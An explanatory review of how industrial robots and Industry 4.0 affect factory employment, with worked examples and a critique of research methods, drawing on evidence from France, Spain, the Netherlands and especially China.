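# Automation, Industry 4.0 and Jobs in Developing-Country Manufacturing Firms

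## How automation can add or remove factory jobs

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. Factories have automated since the first spinning and weaving machines displaced skilled artisans, and people have argued for about as long over whether such machines destroy or create jobs. The current wave, called Industry 4.0, combines robots, sensors, connected machines, data analysis, 3D printing and artificial intelligence in production. Most research on how these technologies affect employment covers rich countries. Evidence from poorer countries is scarcer and more recent, and the findings differ from country to country.

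### Machines and countries

Researchers have counted industrial robots far more carefully than other automation equipment. Most studies use figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. Its page *Industrial Robots* gives the standard definition of an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with three or more axes. An axis is a direction in which the machine can slide or turn, and "reprogrammable" means someone can change its motions without rebuilding it.

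Factories can automate without robots. Computer-controlled machine tools have automated metalwork since the 1960s, though Mayer (2018), in *Robots and Industrialization*, notes that each does a very specific job and lacks a robot's autonomy and dexterity. Mayer also says that in many developing countries simpler mechanisation, such as machines for heavy lifting, still changes factory work alongside robots. An adopter is a firm or plant that has begun to use any of these technologies, so a study that counts only robots will classify some heavily automated factories as non-adopters.

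The phrase "low- and middle-income countries" also depends on a cut-off. The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person. In the year to June 2026, low income meant $1,135 or less and high income meant more than $13,935, with two middle-income groups in between. The Bank revises the list every July, so a label in a study describes a country at one date. In 2026, Viet Nam, the Philippines, Sri Lanka, Jordan and Micronesia rose from lower-middle to upper-middle income, and Togo left the low-income group, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). Togo moved mainly because a census found fewer people than earlier estimates had assumed, which raised its measured income per person.

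Factory jobs are especially important for developing countries. *Industrial Automation and Jobs in an Emerging Economy* (Arias, César and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard path of development as using abundant cheap labour to build up manufacturing, and credits labour-intensive exports with much of East Asia's success. Mayer cites historical research in which a manufacturing share above 18 per cent of total employment was critical for sustained development. In the same research, manufacturing's share of employment predicted later prosperity much better than its share of output. If that pattern still holds, a country that doubles its factory output without adding workers gains less than the increase in output suggests.

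Mayer also warned against predicting job losses solely from a list of what robots can do, because a robot that could do a job may still cost more than the people doing it. In 2018 Mayer judged that robots were not yet suited to low-wage, labour-intensive industries, but expected jobs in those industries to become less protected as robots became cheaper.

### Tasks, displacement and scale

Economists now usually analyse automation by breaking production into tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use the example of a shirt. The tasks include designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving or knitting the cloth and dyeing it, as well as work outside the factory, such as keeping accounts and finding customers. A firm can use people or machines and software for each task. Automation enlarges the set of tasks that machines can do, and a firm switches a task from people to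 machines when machines do it more cheaply.

When a firm automates a task, it needs fewer workers for each unit it makes. This fall in labour demand is the displacement effect. But automation also lowers the cost of the product or improves it, so the firm can sell more. Higher output means more work in all the tasks that people still perform. This is the scale effect, which many papers call the productivity effect. The two effects change labour demand in opposite directions, and theory alone cannot show which is stronger.

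Automation can also come with new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention programming and maintaining high-tech equipment and, in textiles, computerised design and new kinds of market research. They report that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. This figure covers the whole economy of a rich country, though, and a garment factory that gets its designs from a foreign buyer and its software from a foreign vendor may see few of the new tasks.

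Automation can also create jobs at suppliers, since a factory that makes more shirts needs more cloth, packaging and transport. Arias and colleagues note that this gain is smaller when firms import most of their inputs, as many export factories do.

Some new machines displace no workers. In *Automation*, a review of the theory and evidence, Restrepo (2023) distinguishes automating a task from improving a machine that already does it. A factory that replaces an old conveyor with a faster one gets a scale effect from lower costs without taking tasks from workers. Studies that combine both kinds of investment can therefore be expected to find more favorable effects on jobs than studies of robots alone.

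Automation is most dangerous for workers when a machine is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces. The machine still displaces them, but the saving is too small to raise sales by much. Acemoglu and Restrepo observe that this is most likely where the replaced workers earned low wages, as they do at low-wage exporters.

### A factory with 100 workers

A hypothetical factory makes 100,000 units a year with 100 workers. It then automates part of its line, so it needs only 75 workers to make 100,000 units, and its price falls by 10 per cent. If sales stayed the same, it would cut 25 jobs. To keep employing 100 people, it would have to make 133,333 units a year, a third more than before.

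Whether customers will buy a third more depends on the elasticity of demand: the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose the response is the same at every step of the price cut. Sales then grow by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.9^E, where E is the elasticity, and the number of jobs after automation is

jobs = 100 × 0.75 ÷ 0.9^E

The result equals 100 when E is about 2.7. Below that the factory shrinks its workforce, and above it the workforce grows.

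| Elasticity of demand | Units sold | Change in revenue | Jobs in the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111,000 | none | 83 |
| 2 | 123,000 | +11% | 93 |
| 2.7 (break-even) | 133,000 | +20% | 100 |
| 3 | 137,000 | +23% | 103 |
| 4 | 152,000 | +37% | 114 |

At an elasticity of 2, the factory earns more from sales but employs fewer people, so growing sales do not prove that a firm that automates is adding jobs.

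Restrepo derives a general version of this result for small amounts of automation. Compared with a similar firm that does not automate, an adopter's employment changes by roughly

(ε − λ) × g − d

Here ε is the elasticity of demand that the firm faces, g is its productivity gain, and d is the proportion of workers' tasks that the machine took over. The parameter λ measures how readily the firm shifts production towards tasks that have become cheaper, which further reduces the demand for labour. Jobs grow only if demand is elastic enough, and the productivity gain large enough, for the first part to exceed d.

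The 10 per cent price cut in the example is optimistic. Using a quarter fewer workers per unit cuts a factory's costs by 10 per cent only if wages were 40 per cent of costs and the machine was free. If wages are a fifth of costs, the saving is at most 5 per cent, and the break-even elasticity rises to about 5.6. If the owner keeps the saving as profit, the price does not fall and there is no scale effect. However, a machine may also raise quality or speed up delivery, which can win orders without a price cut. Low wages make the machine's cost advantage small, so in poor countries much of the case for job growth depends on such gains.

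### Whose customers the factory wins

At an elasticity of 3, the factory sells about 37,000 more units and employs three more people. Suppose all of those extra sales are taken from domestic rivals that have not automated and still need one worker per 1,000 units. The rivals then cut about 37 jobs, so the industry makes the same number of units as before with about 34 fewer workers.

Economists call it business stealing when an automating firm grows by taking sales from competitors, which then cut jobs. In the example, the industry loses jobs overall if more than about 3,000 of the firm's 37,000 extra units are sales taken from domestic rivals. If those rivals bought the same cloth, the shift in sales does not increase demand for cloth, so suppliers do not add jobs to offset the loss.

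If the customers came from foreign producers instead, the losses fall abroad. The domestic industry keeps its three additional jobs, and local suppliers can sell inputs for 37,000 more units. Some of those foreign producers may be factories in other developing countries.

There is evidence of both effects in France. It is a rich country, but its records let researchers track both the firms that adopt robots and their competitors. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) tracked 55,390 French manufacturing firms from 2010 to 2015, of which 598 bought robots. Employment in the adopters grew 10.9 per cent more than in comparable firms. But when robot adoption among a firm's competitors rose by 10 percentage points, the firm's own employment fell by 2.5 per cent. Combining the two effects, they calculated that the average level of robot adoption in their sample was associated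 with a 3.2 per cent fall in industry employment, made up of a 0.7 per cent gain in the adopters and a 3.9 per cent loss in other firms.

The estimate for competitors is imprecise, with a margin of error running from a loss of about 0.4 per cent to one of about 4.6 per cent. The firms that adopted robots might also have grown without them, in which case the results overstate how much robots helped those firms. Most of this research has the same problem.

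Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2022), in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, reached a more hopeful result with French data for 1995 to 2017. They too found that competitors lost jobs when a firm invested. But total industry employment rose with investment in industries that faced strong import competition, and they found no significant effect in industries where imports mattered less. They argue that a French firm in an open industry takes sales from foreign firms making close substitutes, while one in a sheltered industry takes them from other French firms.

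The two studies may have reached different results partly because they looked at different machines. Aghion and colleagues measured industrial equipment in general, and their test of cause and effect relied on firms that already imported automated machinery. Restrepo interprets their result as evidence about better machines for tasks that firms had already automated, which would be expected to displace few workers. That interpretation is plausible, but unlike the foreign-competition explanation, it does not account for why the employment gains appear only in industries open to trade.

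Restrepo argues that elasticities of demand are a poor guide to what happens to workers overall, since they mostly reflect how customers move between firms. This is right in a closed economy. A single factory faces elastic demand largely because buyers can switch to it from the factory next door, so when it protects jobs by winning sales, its rivals lose jobs. Arias and colleagues give elasticity much more weight in Viet Nam, where they argue that exporters facing elastic world demand can expand enough to offset the labour that robots save. Both can be right if most of the extra sales come from abroad. Researchers would have to check this for each industry, and they cannot do so by studying only the firms that automate.

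### Four ways to count the jobs

In the invented example, at an elasticity of 3, the factory that automates gains three jobs while its industry loses 34. Industry employment can also rise. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites work by Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, who found that cheaper robots raised both robot use and employment in the industries that adopted them, because output expanded. Industry job counts still leave out people who find work in other industries and workers displaced by the machines.

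Counting jobs by district captures some effects that an industry count misses. People who lose factory jobs may find work in shops, transport or construction, and the wages that a growing factory pays create demand for all three. *Jobs and technology in general equilibrium* treats these links between sectors as a separate channel from displacement and demand growth, one that can change the direction of the result as well as its size. Restrepo's review compares two rich countries, the United States and Germany. In the United States between 1990 and 2007, each additional robot reduced manufacturing employment in an exposed region by two to three jobs, and total employment fell relative to other regions. In Germany, each robot reduced manufacturing employment by about two jobs, but total regional employment did not fall because young people entering the labour market found work in business services.

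Comparing districts can give a misleading picture of how automation affects national employment. If the adopter is in one district and all its rivals are in another, the first district gains 3 jobs and the second loses 37. A researcher who compares the two will find that the automating district did better by 40 jobs, although the country has lost 34. Such estimates measure how exposed districts fared relative to others, so calculating a national total requires separate evidence on what happened elsewhere.

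Individual workers can lose their jobs even when a factory's total workforce grows. Suppose the machine took over packing, and the factory had 25 packers. Its other 75 workers cannot make 37 per cent more units on their own, so it hires 28 people for the remaining tasks. The workforce grows from 100 to 103, but all 25 packers may be out of a job. They could take some of the 28 new jobs if they have the skills and the factory wants them. In a study of Dutch firms from 2000 to 2016, summarised by Restrepo, Bessen and colleagues followed the people already employed when a firm made a large investment in automation. Over the next five years, those workers were more likely to leave and lost income equal to about 10 per cent of one year's earnings, compared with similar workers elsewhere.

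In poorer countries, workers displaced by automation may not show up as unemployed. Many cannot afford to go without work, so they take informal jobs, meaning jobs without a registered contract or social insurance. Arias and colleagues found this pattern in Viet Nam, where employment rose in the districts most exposed to robots while low-skilled workers there lost formal jobs.

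## How studies measure automation and isolate its effect

To measure how a machine affected jobs in a factory, researchers have to establish that the factory has the machine and estimate how many people the factory would employ without it. Records of robot use are patchy. Researchers can't observe what employment would be without the machine, so they infer it from other factories or places, and a poor comparison can make a job loss look like a gain.

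### Finding the machines

Japan and Germany account for about half of world robot exports, so researchers studying other countries often use customs records to identify firms that adopt robots. Industrial robots have their own code in the international trade classification, and a firm that imports goods under that code counts as an adopter from then on. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2023) uses French records for 1994 to 2013 and identifies 859 robot importers among 57,110 manufacturing firms.

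Customs records can misclassify firms. A dealer who imports robots for resale looks like an adopter, while a factory that buys from the dealer, or from a domestic robot maker, looks like a non-adopter. Small traders may not have to itemise their purchases. In the Netherlands, the threshold for itemising trade within the EU is €1.2 million a year (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025, *Robots and Workers*). Adopters that the records miss end up in the comparison group, which tends to make adopters and non-adopters look more alike than they are.

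Surveys avoid this problem by asking firms directly. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) uses a Spanish survey of about 1,900 manufacturing firms a year from 1990 to 2016. Every four years, firms answered yes or no to whether they used robots in production, so the data do not distinguish a firm with one robot from a firm with 500. Self-reports can also be wrong. Of the 644 firms that adopted robots during the period, 70 reported starting and stopping more than once. Koch and colleagues dropped these firms from their main analysis because they could not tell what the answers meant. Many other technology surveys cover a single year, so researchers can compare users with non-users but cannot see what happened when firms adopted the technology.

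Where nobody has recorded which firms use robots, researchers estimate robot exposure from the IFR's industry counts. According to Arias and colleagues, the IFR gets its figures from robot suppliers and covers about 90 per cent of the world market. It calculates a country's robot stock by adding up the last 12 years of installations, so the total includes robots scrapped within that period and omits older ones still in use.

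An exposure measure divides an industry's robots among districts, workers or plants without showing which ones have them. It treats all firms in an industry as equally likely to automate, but firms differ in how likely they are to do so. In Spain in 2014, about 60 per cent of firms with more than 200 employees used robots, compared with almost 20 per cent of smaller firms. Some researchers refine the estimate with information about each plant. Research on Indonesia, for example, uses workers' education.

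### Growing firms buy robots

French firms employed about 11 per cent more people after they began importing robots, compared with other firms in the same industry and after allowing for permanent differences between firms. Bonfiglioli and colleagues argue that rising demand, rather than the robots themselves, explains much of this increase. A firm that wins new customers hires people to serve them, and it also has more reason to automate because it can spread the fixed cost of a robot line over more units.

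Suppose new orders alone would take a firm from 100 workers to 130, but the firm also buys robots that do the work of 15 workers. Its workforce rises to 115. A researcher who compares it with a firm that stayed at 100 will wrongly conclude that the robots created 15 jobs rather than removing 15.

Koch and colleagues found that Spanish firms that adopted robots between 1990 and 1998 increased employment by more than 50 per cent from 1998 to 2016, while firms that never used robots cut theirs by more than 20 per cent. But they also found that exporters and firms with higher output were more likely to adopt robots later, and such firms might well have outgrown the others without robots.

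### Matching and difference-in-differences

The simplest correction is to compare changes instead of levels. If an adopter grows from 200 workers to 230 (15 per cent) while a similar non-adopter grows from 200 to 210 (5 per cent), the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any permanent difference between the firms. It requires "parallel trends", meaning that the two firms would have grown at the same rate without the robots.

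Parallel trends are more plausible between firms that were similar beforehand. Koch and colleagues therefore estimated each firm's probability of adopting robots from its sales, productivity, recent growth, exporting, foreign ownership and several other characteristics in the previous year. They gave an adopter with probability p a weight of 1 ÷ p, and a non-adopter a weight of 1 ÷ (1 − p). A non-adopter with an estimated probability of 80 per cent counts five times, while one with a probability of 20 per cent counts 1.25 times. Adopters with low estimated probabilities also get more weight, so the two groups end up with similar characteristics.

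With this method, adopting robots raised employment by around 10 per cent and output by almost 25 per cent within four years. Low-skilled employment rose too. The adoption dates are approximate because a firm reporting robots for the first time could have bought them up to three years earlier.

Matching can only use what the data contain. If a firm has just signed a large contract that does not yet show up in its sales, it will look similar to the firms it is matched with and then outgrow them. To check for this, Koch and colleagues tested whether future adopters already had unusually high output four years before they reported using robots. Before reweighting, their output was about 7 per cent higher. After reweighting, the difference was still about 7 per cent, but its margin of error had grown and it was no longer statistically significant. Koch and colleagues took the loss of significance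 as support for their method, but some of the later growth may still have had causes other than robots.

Difference-in-differences estimates are also biased if the adopter's robots affect the comparison firms. Koch and colleagues compared firms in the same industry, which are likely to be rivals. They found that non-adopters lost about 10 per cent of their jobs when the share of industry sales made by robot users rose from zero to one-half. Some of the gap between adopters and non-adopters may therefore come from job losses at rivals rather than gains at adopters.

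This estimate of business stealing has its own difficulty, because robot users' share of sales rises automatically if non-adopters shrink for any reason. The result held when Koch and colleagues instead used the proportion of firms with robots, which makes that explanation less likely, but the loss at non-adopters was not statistically significant when they used the IFR's robot stocks. They did not calculate an industry total, and they caution that their survey covers only a sample of firms and that effects can spread to other industries.

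Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen found the same pattern in the Netherlands between 2009 and 2020, with employment rising about 4 per cent in adopters and falling in their competitors. Selection also affected their estimates for individual workers. Hourly wages were 5.4 per cent lower in adopters than in other firms for workers whose tasks robots could do, and 3.4 per cent higher for the rest. When they followed the same individuals over time, the loss shrank to 1 per cent and the gain to 1.5 per cent. Adopters had already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots do not do.

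### Event studies

An event study applies difference-in-differences separately to each year before and after adoption. If the parallel-trends assumption holds, outcomes at adopters and other firms should follow similar trends until the adopters install robots.

In France, adopters' sales and employment both grew roughly 9 per cent more than other firms' in the years before their first robot import. After the import, their lead in employment stopped widening and gradually faded. One would expect this sequence if rising demand led firms to expand and then automate, and if the robots later reduced the firms' need for workers.

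A flat line before adoption is evidence that the robots caused the later change, but not proof. A firm that wins a contract and orders robots in the same year would show no unusual growth beforehand and a jump afterwards, and the event study's estimate of the robots' effect would include the whole jump, even the part due to the contract.

### Instruments and the French test

To deal with such coincidences, researchers look for an instrument, which is something that changes automation but affects jobs only through automation. Research on Brazil, for example, uses a change in the tariff on imported machines. Suppose a tariff cut raises the share of affected firms with robots by 10 percentage points, and average employment across all the affected firms falls by 0.5 per cent. If the tariff cut affected jobs only through robots, the firms that automated because of it must have cut employment by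 about 5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.10).

The calculation fails if the instrument affects jobs other than through automation. If the government cut tariffs on finished goods at the same time, competing imports could explain the job losses. Even with a good instrument, the estimate applies only to firms that automated because of it, and other firms may respond differently.

Bonfiglioli and colleagues looked for variation of this kind within France. They combined two measures taken at the start of their period:

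- how well robots suited the industry, measured by robots' share of the capital stock at the other firms in it;
- how much of the firm's own workforce was in occupations that robots could replace. Unskilled industrial workers scored 0.7 on a scale from zero to one, and most professional and office occupations scored zero.

The study multiplied its measure of a firm's replaceable workers by its measure of how well robots suit the firm's industry, because replaceable workers matter little where no suitable robot exists. It then compared long-run employment growth across 36,584 firms, controlling for each measure separately to isolate the effect of the combination. Having many replaceable workers rather than few reduced a firm's annual employment growth by 0.36 percentage points more in industries well suited to robots than in poorly suited ones. Output per worker rose with this combined exposure,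 but sales did not rise significantly.

They also used this exposure as an instrument for actual robot imports. Adopters' employment had grown about 2.4 per cent a year faster than other firms'. They split that figure into a fall of 2.8 per cent a year from adoption caused by exposure and a rise of 5.25 per cent a year from adoption caused by demand. The split is very uncertain, because exposure explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in adoption and the underlying estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

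In the same study, Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that exposure reduced employment just as much in firms that never imported a robot. They treat this as confirmation, since those firms could have bought robots from French suppliers. But the same result would appear if exposed firms were losing business for some other reason, such as competition from low-wage countries or from rivals that had automated. The effect on jobs was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted a wider range of machinery, or when they replaced French robot imports with IFR counts for US industries.

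The French evidence shows clearly that firms adopting robots were already growing, but it is less clear that the robots then cut jobs in the factories that installed them. Earlier growth is likely to bias comparisons in poorer countries too, since firms there also expand and invest when orders rise. The size of any job loss may be different in those countries, because the French estimates come from a high-wage economy and the robots of 1994 to 2013.

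### From industry robots to district exposure

Most research on districts uses a shift-share design, which combines each place's initial mix of industries with later industry-wide robot growth. The exposure of district d in year t is

exposure(d, t) = Σ over industries i of [share of d's workers in industry i at the start] × [robots per thousand workers in industry i in year t]

Two hypothetical districts are in a country that starts with no robots. The electronics industry then acquires 10 robots per thousand workers, the garment industry acquires one, and all other industries acquire none.

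| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial share of workers in electronics | 30% | 5% |
| Initial share of workers in garments | 10% | 60% |
| Exposure from electronics | 0.30 × 10 = 3.0 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 |
| Exposure from garments | 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.60 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Total robots per thousand workers | 3.1 | 1.1 |

The shares stay fixed at their initial values, so a district cannot become more exposed just because new factories open there. The figures are still estimates, because District A's exposure would be the same even if every electronics factory there assembled its products by hand.

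Robot use in a country's own industries can respond to demand. If electronics is booming, its factories will both hire and automate, and District A will do well for reasons unrelated to robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) dealt with this in *Robots and Jobs*, their study of the United States from 1990 to 2007, by using robot growth in the same industries in European countries that were ahead in robotics. Arias and colleagues' instrument for Viet Nam was average robot use in 56 other countries. The reasoning is that robot growth abroad reflects better and cheaper machines, not local conditions. This reasoning fails if the boom is worldwide, since strong global demand for phones would raise both robot use abroad and hiring in a phone-exporting district.

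*A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) describes two ways to justify a shift-share design. A researcher can argue that robot growth was as good as random across many industries, in which case it does not matter that districts differ. Or the researcher can argue that districts with different industries would have followed parallel trends without robots, which makes the design a form of difference-in-differences.

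Both arguments are hard to defend in studies of robots. The US data distinguish only 19 industries, and car making had 38 per cent of the robots, so a few industries could account for the result. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that their result did not depend on the car industry. The problem for the parallel-trends argument is that, as *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018) points out, studies of robots and of Chinese imports use similar employment shares. A district with many electronics factories may be exposed to both, and researchers cannot tell from its initial mix of industries which of them changed employment.

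Nearly all robots are in manufacturing, so a district's exposure also depends on how many factories it had to begin with. Borusyak and colleagues warn that this problem arises whenever the industry shares in the exposure formula add up to less than one. Researchers can control for the initial importance of manufacturing and for exposure to Chinese trade, and can check whether exposed districts were already following different trends. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no such difference in the United States between 1970 and 1990. These checks help account for other possible causes, but only those that researchers have thought of and measured.

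### Why the estimates are relative

Suppose employment grows by 8 per cent in District A and 4 per cent in District B, and District A's exposure is higher by two robots per thousand workers. The estimate is then that each additional robot per thousand workers raises employment by 2 per cent, assuming the districts are otherwise equal.

Even then, like any comparison between districts, it does not measure the total effect on national employment. Robots might have raised employment by 4 per cent in A and had no effect in B, or had no effect in A and reduced employment by 4 per cent in B. The estimate is the same in both cases, because the comparison removes any effect that all districts share. Migration can also widen the gap when people move from B to A for work.

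Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points in an exposed area relative to an unexposed one, or about six jobs per robot. To turn this into a national estimate, they used a model of how areas affect each other, which added the benefits to the rest of the country from cheaper goods and from profits shared across regions. This reduced the estimated loss to about 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot. The reduction of nearly half depends on the model's assumptions about trade and profits rather than on the comparison between areas.

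## Chinese firms that import robots

Chinese factories bought about 380 industrial robots in 2000 and 87,000 in 2016, and by then they had more in use than factories in any other country. *The Rise of Robots in China* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2019) links this growth to government support and the end of cheap labour. Average urban wages rose 10 per cent a year after inflation from 2005 to 2016. By 2015 an hour of factory labour in China cost about $3.30, more than in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, India or Viet Nam, so a robot that paid for itself in China might still have been too expensive in those countries.

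Most studies of Chinese adopters identify them from customs records of robot imports and use data that end in 2012 or 2013, before the boom in robot sales. Sales from 2013 to 2016 totalled about 249,000 robots, equal to nearly three-quarters of the stock in 2016. The best firm-level evidence therefore describes a small group of early adopters.

### Who uses robots

In the 2016 China Employer-Employee Survey, 8.6 per cent of 1,115 manufacturers in coastal Guangdong and inland Hubei reported using robots in 2015. The survey selected firms with a probability proportional to their workforce, which overrepresents large firms, so the share of all manufacturers using robots was probably lower.

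Firm size was the strongest predictor of robot use. Cheng and colleagues compared firms in the same province and industry, and found that a firm one standard deviation larger than average was 8.3 percentage points more likely to use robots. Firms with more capital per worker were also more likely to use them.

Location mattered mainly because industries cluster. More than 20 per cent of the surveyed firms used robots in Huizhou, an electronics centre in Guangdong, while none did in Qianjiang in Hubei, where firms mostly make garments and leather goods. But a firm's province and industry together explained only 9 per cent of the variation in robot use, so exposure measures based on industry robot counts miss most of the differences between firms.

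State-owned and collectively owned firms made up 12 per cent of the sample. They were about 4 percentage points less likely to use robots than private firms of similar size and capital intensity, though this difference was within the margin of error. Political connections may have increased robot use. When Cheng and colleagues allowed for a dozen other characteristics, firms whose chief executive belonged to the Communist Party were 4.8 percentage points more likely to use robots. Only 15 per cent of robot users reported receiving a subsidy specifically for robots.

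Robots were also more common in firms where a larger share of workers left voluntarily. In the average firm, these departures amounted to 31 per cent of the workforce in a year. Dismissals and other involuntary departures had no clear connection with robot use. Cheng and colleagues conclude that robots displaced few workers.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. When turnover is high, job cuts are easy to overlook because a factory can make them without dismissing anyone. Suppose 62 of a factory's 200 workers quit during the year, and new robots do the work of 20. If the factory hires only 42 replacements, it ends up with 20 fewer jobs.

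The city of Dongguan in Guangdong began subsidising the "replacement of workers with robots" in 2014. By the end of 2015, 1,262 firms had applied for the money and their investments had removed 71,000 jobs, according to a 2016 article in the state newspaper *People's Daily*, which Cheng and colleagues quote. But the deputy mayor said that more than 75 per cent of the participating firms had kept or increased their workforce. Both statements can be true if some firms cut many jobs, or if firms moved people from automated tasks to other work. City officials also had a reason to present their programme favourably.

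### Higher minimum wages and robot purchases

Wages and robot use rose together in China, but this does not prove that expensive labour caused firms to automate. *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China* (Fan, Hu and Tang, 2021) tests for a causal link by comparing firms in neighbouring cities on opposite sides of provincial borders. Minimum wages differ between these cities, but customers, transport links and the supply of workers are probably similar. If robot adoption rises more where the minimum wage rises more, labour costs are a likely reason. The comparison would fail if a province raised its minimum wage and began subsidising robots at the same time.

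From 2008 to 2012, a 10 per cent higher minimum wage raised a firm's probability of adopting robots by 0.11 percentage points, or about one extra adopter for every 900 firms. This was an increase of almost 60 per cent relative to the average probability of 0.19 per cent. From 2004 to 2007 the effect was negligible. The 0.19 per cent average is far below the 8.6 per cent in the employer survey, partly because it counts only firms that imported robots and covers earlier years.

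*Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (2026), by Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, uses a similar border comparison for the United States, with data for 1992 to 2021. It finds that a 10 per cent higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8 per cent of its average. The proportional response in China was about seven times as large, although robot adoption there started from a very low base.

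In China, the response to the minimum wage was strongest among private firms, more productive firms, firms near the coast and industries that rely on skilled labour. These industries reacted more even though a minimum wage sets a floor only for the lowest paid, possibly because suitable robots existed for electronics and car making but hardly any for sewing clothes.

These results matter for jobs because a firm's reason for automating affects whether it then hires or cuts workers. A firm that buys robots because its wage bill has risen has no new orders that would require more workers. In the French study by Bonfiglioli and colleagues, adoption driven by demand was associated with hiring, while adoption driven by the suitability of robots was associated with job losses. Fan and colleagues show that at least some Chinese firms adopted robots to save labour.

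### One robot for fifteen workers

Freeman, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China*, used robot import records to follow Chinese firms from 2001 to 2012, when more than 80 per cent of the country's robots came from abroad. They too found that higher minimum wages led firms to adopt robots, especially large firms and those in industries with a lot of routine work. They estimated that adopters' productivity, employment, average wages and market share rose.

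An earlier version of the research, *Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China* (2020), also reported that one robot replaced about 15 workers on average. This need not conflict with rising employment, because the two figures measure different things.

The figure of 15 comes from a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to the labour, machines and other inputs it uses. The simplest version that could give such a result treats a robot as a group of extra workers:

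output = A × (workers + 15 × robots)

Here A is the amount each worker produces. In this equation, a firm that adds one robot can make the same output with 15 fewer workers. This figure does not measure how many workers firms actually dismissed.

A hypothetical factory with 300 workers buys two robots, which can do the work of 30 people. Its workforce then depends on how much it sells:

| Change in output | Workers needed without robots | Workers needed with two robots |
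|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 270 |
| +10% | 330 | 300 |
| +20% | 360 | 330 |

In every row, each robot replaces 15 workers. But if output grows by 20 per cent, the factory employs 30 more people than before it bought the robots. Whether the robots created those jobs depends on how much of the growth they caused. If all the new orders came because the robots lowered costs or improved quality, the robots added 30 jobs. If the orders would have come anyway, the factory would have hired 60 people without robots, so the robots removed 30 jobs.

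The figure of 15 may itself be too high. Firms tend to buy robots when orders are strong and their production lines are busy, so a production function estimate of the robots' effect can include extra output that they did not cause. Firms may also install conveyors, sensors and software along with a robot, and unless the equation measures this equipment separately, the robot's estimated effect will include the equipment's contribution.

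The evidence that adopters hired more people has a similar weakness, because a large new contract can lead a firm to hire and automate in the same year. Such contracts were common in this period, since China's manufacturing exports grew by an average of more than 25 per cent a year before 2010.

Minimum wages are not a good instrument for robot adoption, even though they give firms a reason to automate that is unrelated to new orders. A higher minimum wage also changes hiring and average pay in firms that have no robots, and local governments may raise it faster when business is good. The study by Freeman and colleagues therefore gives stronger evidence on why firms adopted robots than on how adoption affected employment. Growth probably caused some of the adoption, so the estimated job gains are likely to include hiring that would have happened without robots. Adopters' market share also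 rose, which suggests that they took sales from competitors, an effect that a study of adopters alone cannot measure.

### Other firms, other cities

Other Chinese studies differ on whether robots raise or lower employment. Lin and Li (2023) summarise three of them in *国内外工业机器人应用对制造业就业的影响分析* ("How Industrial Robots at Home and Abroad Affect Manufacturing Employment"). Li, Wang and Bao (2021) used data on industrial firms from 2000 to 2013 and found that robot use raised employment. Wang and Dong (2020) found that robots replaced labour at publicly listed manufacturers. Kong and colleagues (2020) found that local employment fell as robot use grew.

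Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and Dong estimated each firm's exposure to robots from robot use in its industry, so their figures include firms that had no robots and may have lost sales to rivals that did. Li, Wang and Bao studied firms' own use of robots, and firms that choose to automate are often already expanding.

Lin and Li studied 277 Chinese cities between 2005 and 2015, using robot growth in Brazil, India, Indonesia and Mexico as an instrument for robot growth in China. Manufacturing's share of the working population rose more in cities whose industries were adopting more robots. The gain was statistically significant only among people with at least a bachelor's degree, and only in eastern China. For people with a high school education or less, the estimate was almost zero.

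The same cities lost service jobs. In the main estimates, services' share of the working population fell by almost exactly as much as manufacturing's share rose. Robots therefore seem to have shifted workers between sectors more than they changed total employment. In a study of factories alone, the whole increase in manufacturing would look like a gain in employment.

Lin and Li also examined robots in six European countries that buy Chinese goods. When robots spread there, Chinese cities that supplied parts and materials gained factory jobs, while those that supplied finished goods lost them. European factories that automate may expand and order more parts, or start making finished products they used to import. Both estimates rely on the same local mix of industries, so the two effects are hard to separate.

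*Robots and Skill-Biased Development in Employment Structure*, a firm-level study by Tang, Huang and Liu (2021), found that robot adoption in China benefited higher-skilled workers. This is a case of skill upgrading, a rise in the share of educated or technically trained people in a firm's workforce. A firm that adopts robots can upgrade its workforce and still employ more people in total, but a packer or welder who loses a job may not qualify for the new ones.

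### The workers in exposed cities

In *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024) studied what happened to individuals using the China Family Panel Studies, a household survey that interviews the same people every two years. They followed 7,098 people from 2010 to 2016, all aged 16 to 59 and in non-agricultural wage work at the start.

The survey does not record who worked beside a robot, so Giuntella and colleagues estimated each city's exposure to robots with a shift-share design based on its industry mix in 2000. Their instrument was average robot use in nine European countries. They compared the same people across years, so fixed characteristics such as schooling or talent could not produce the result.

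A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure lowered the probability of having a job by 5.4 percentage points. The average probability was 81 per cent, so this was a relative fall of almost 7 per cent. Most of the fall was matched by a rise in unemployment of 4.3 points. The increase in people leaving the labour force was smaller and not statistically significant.

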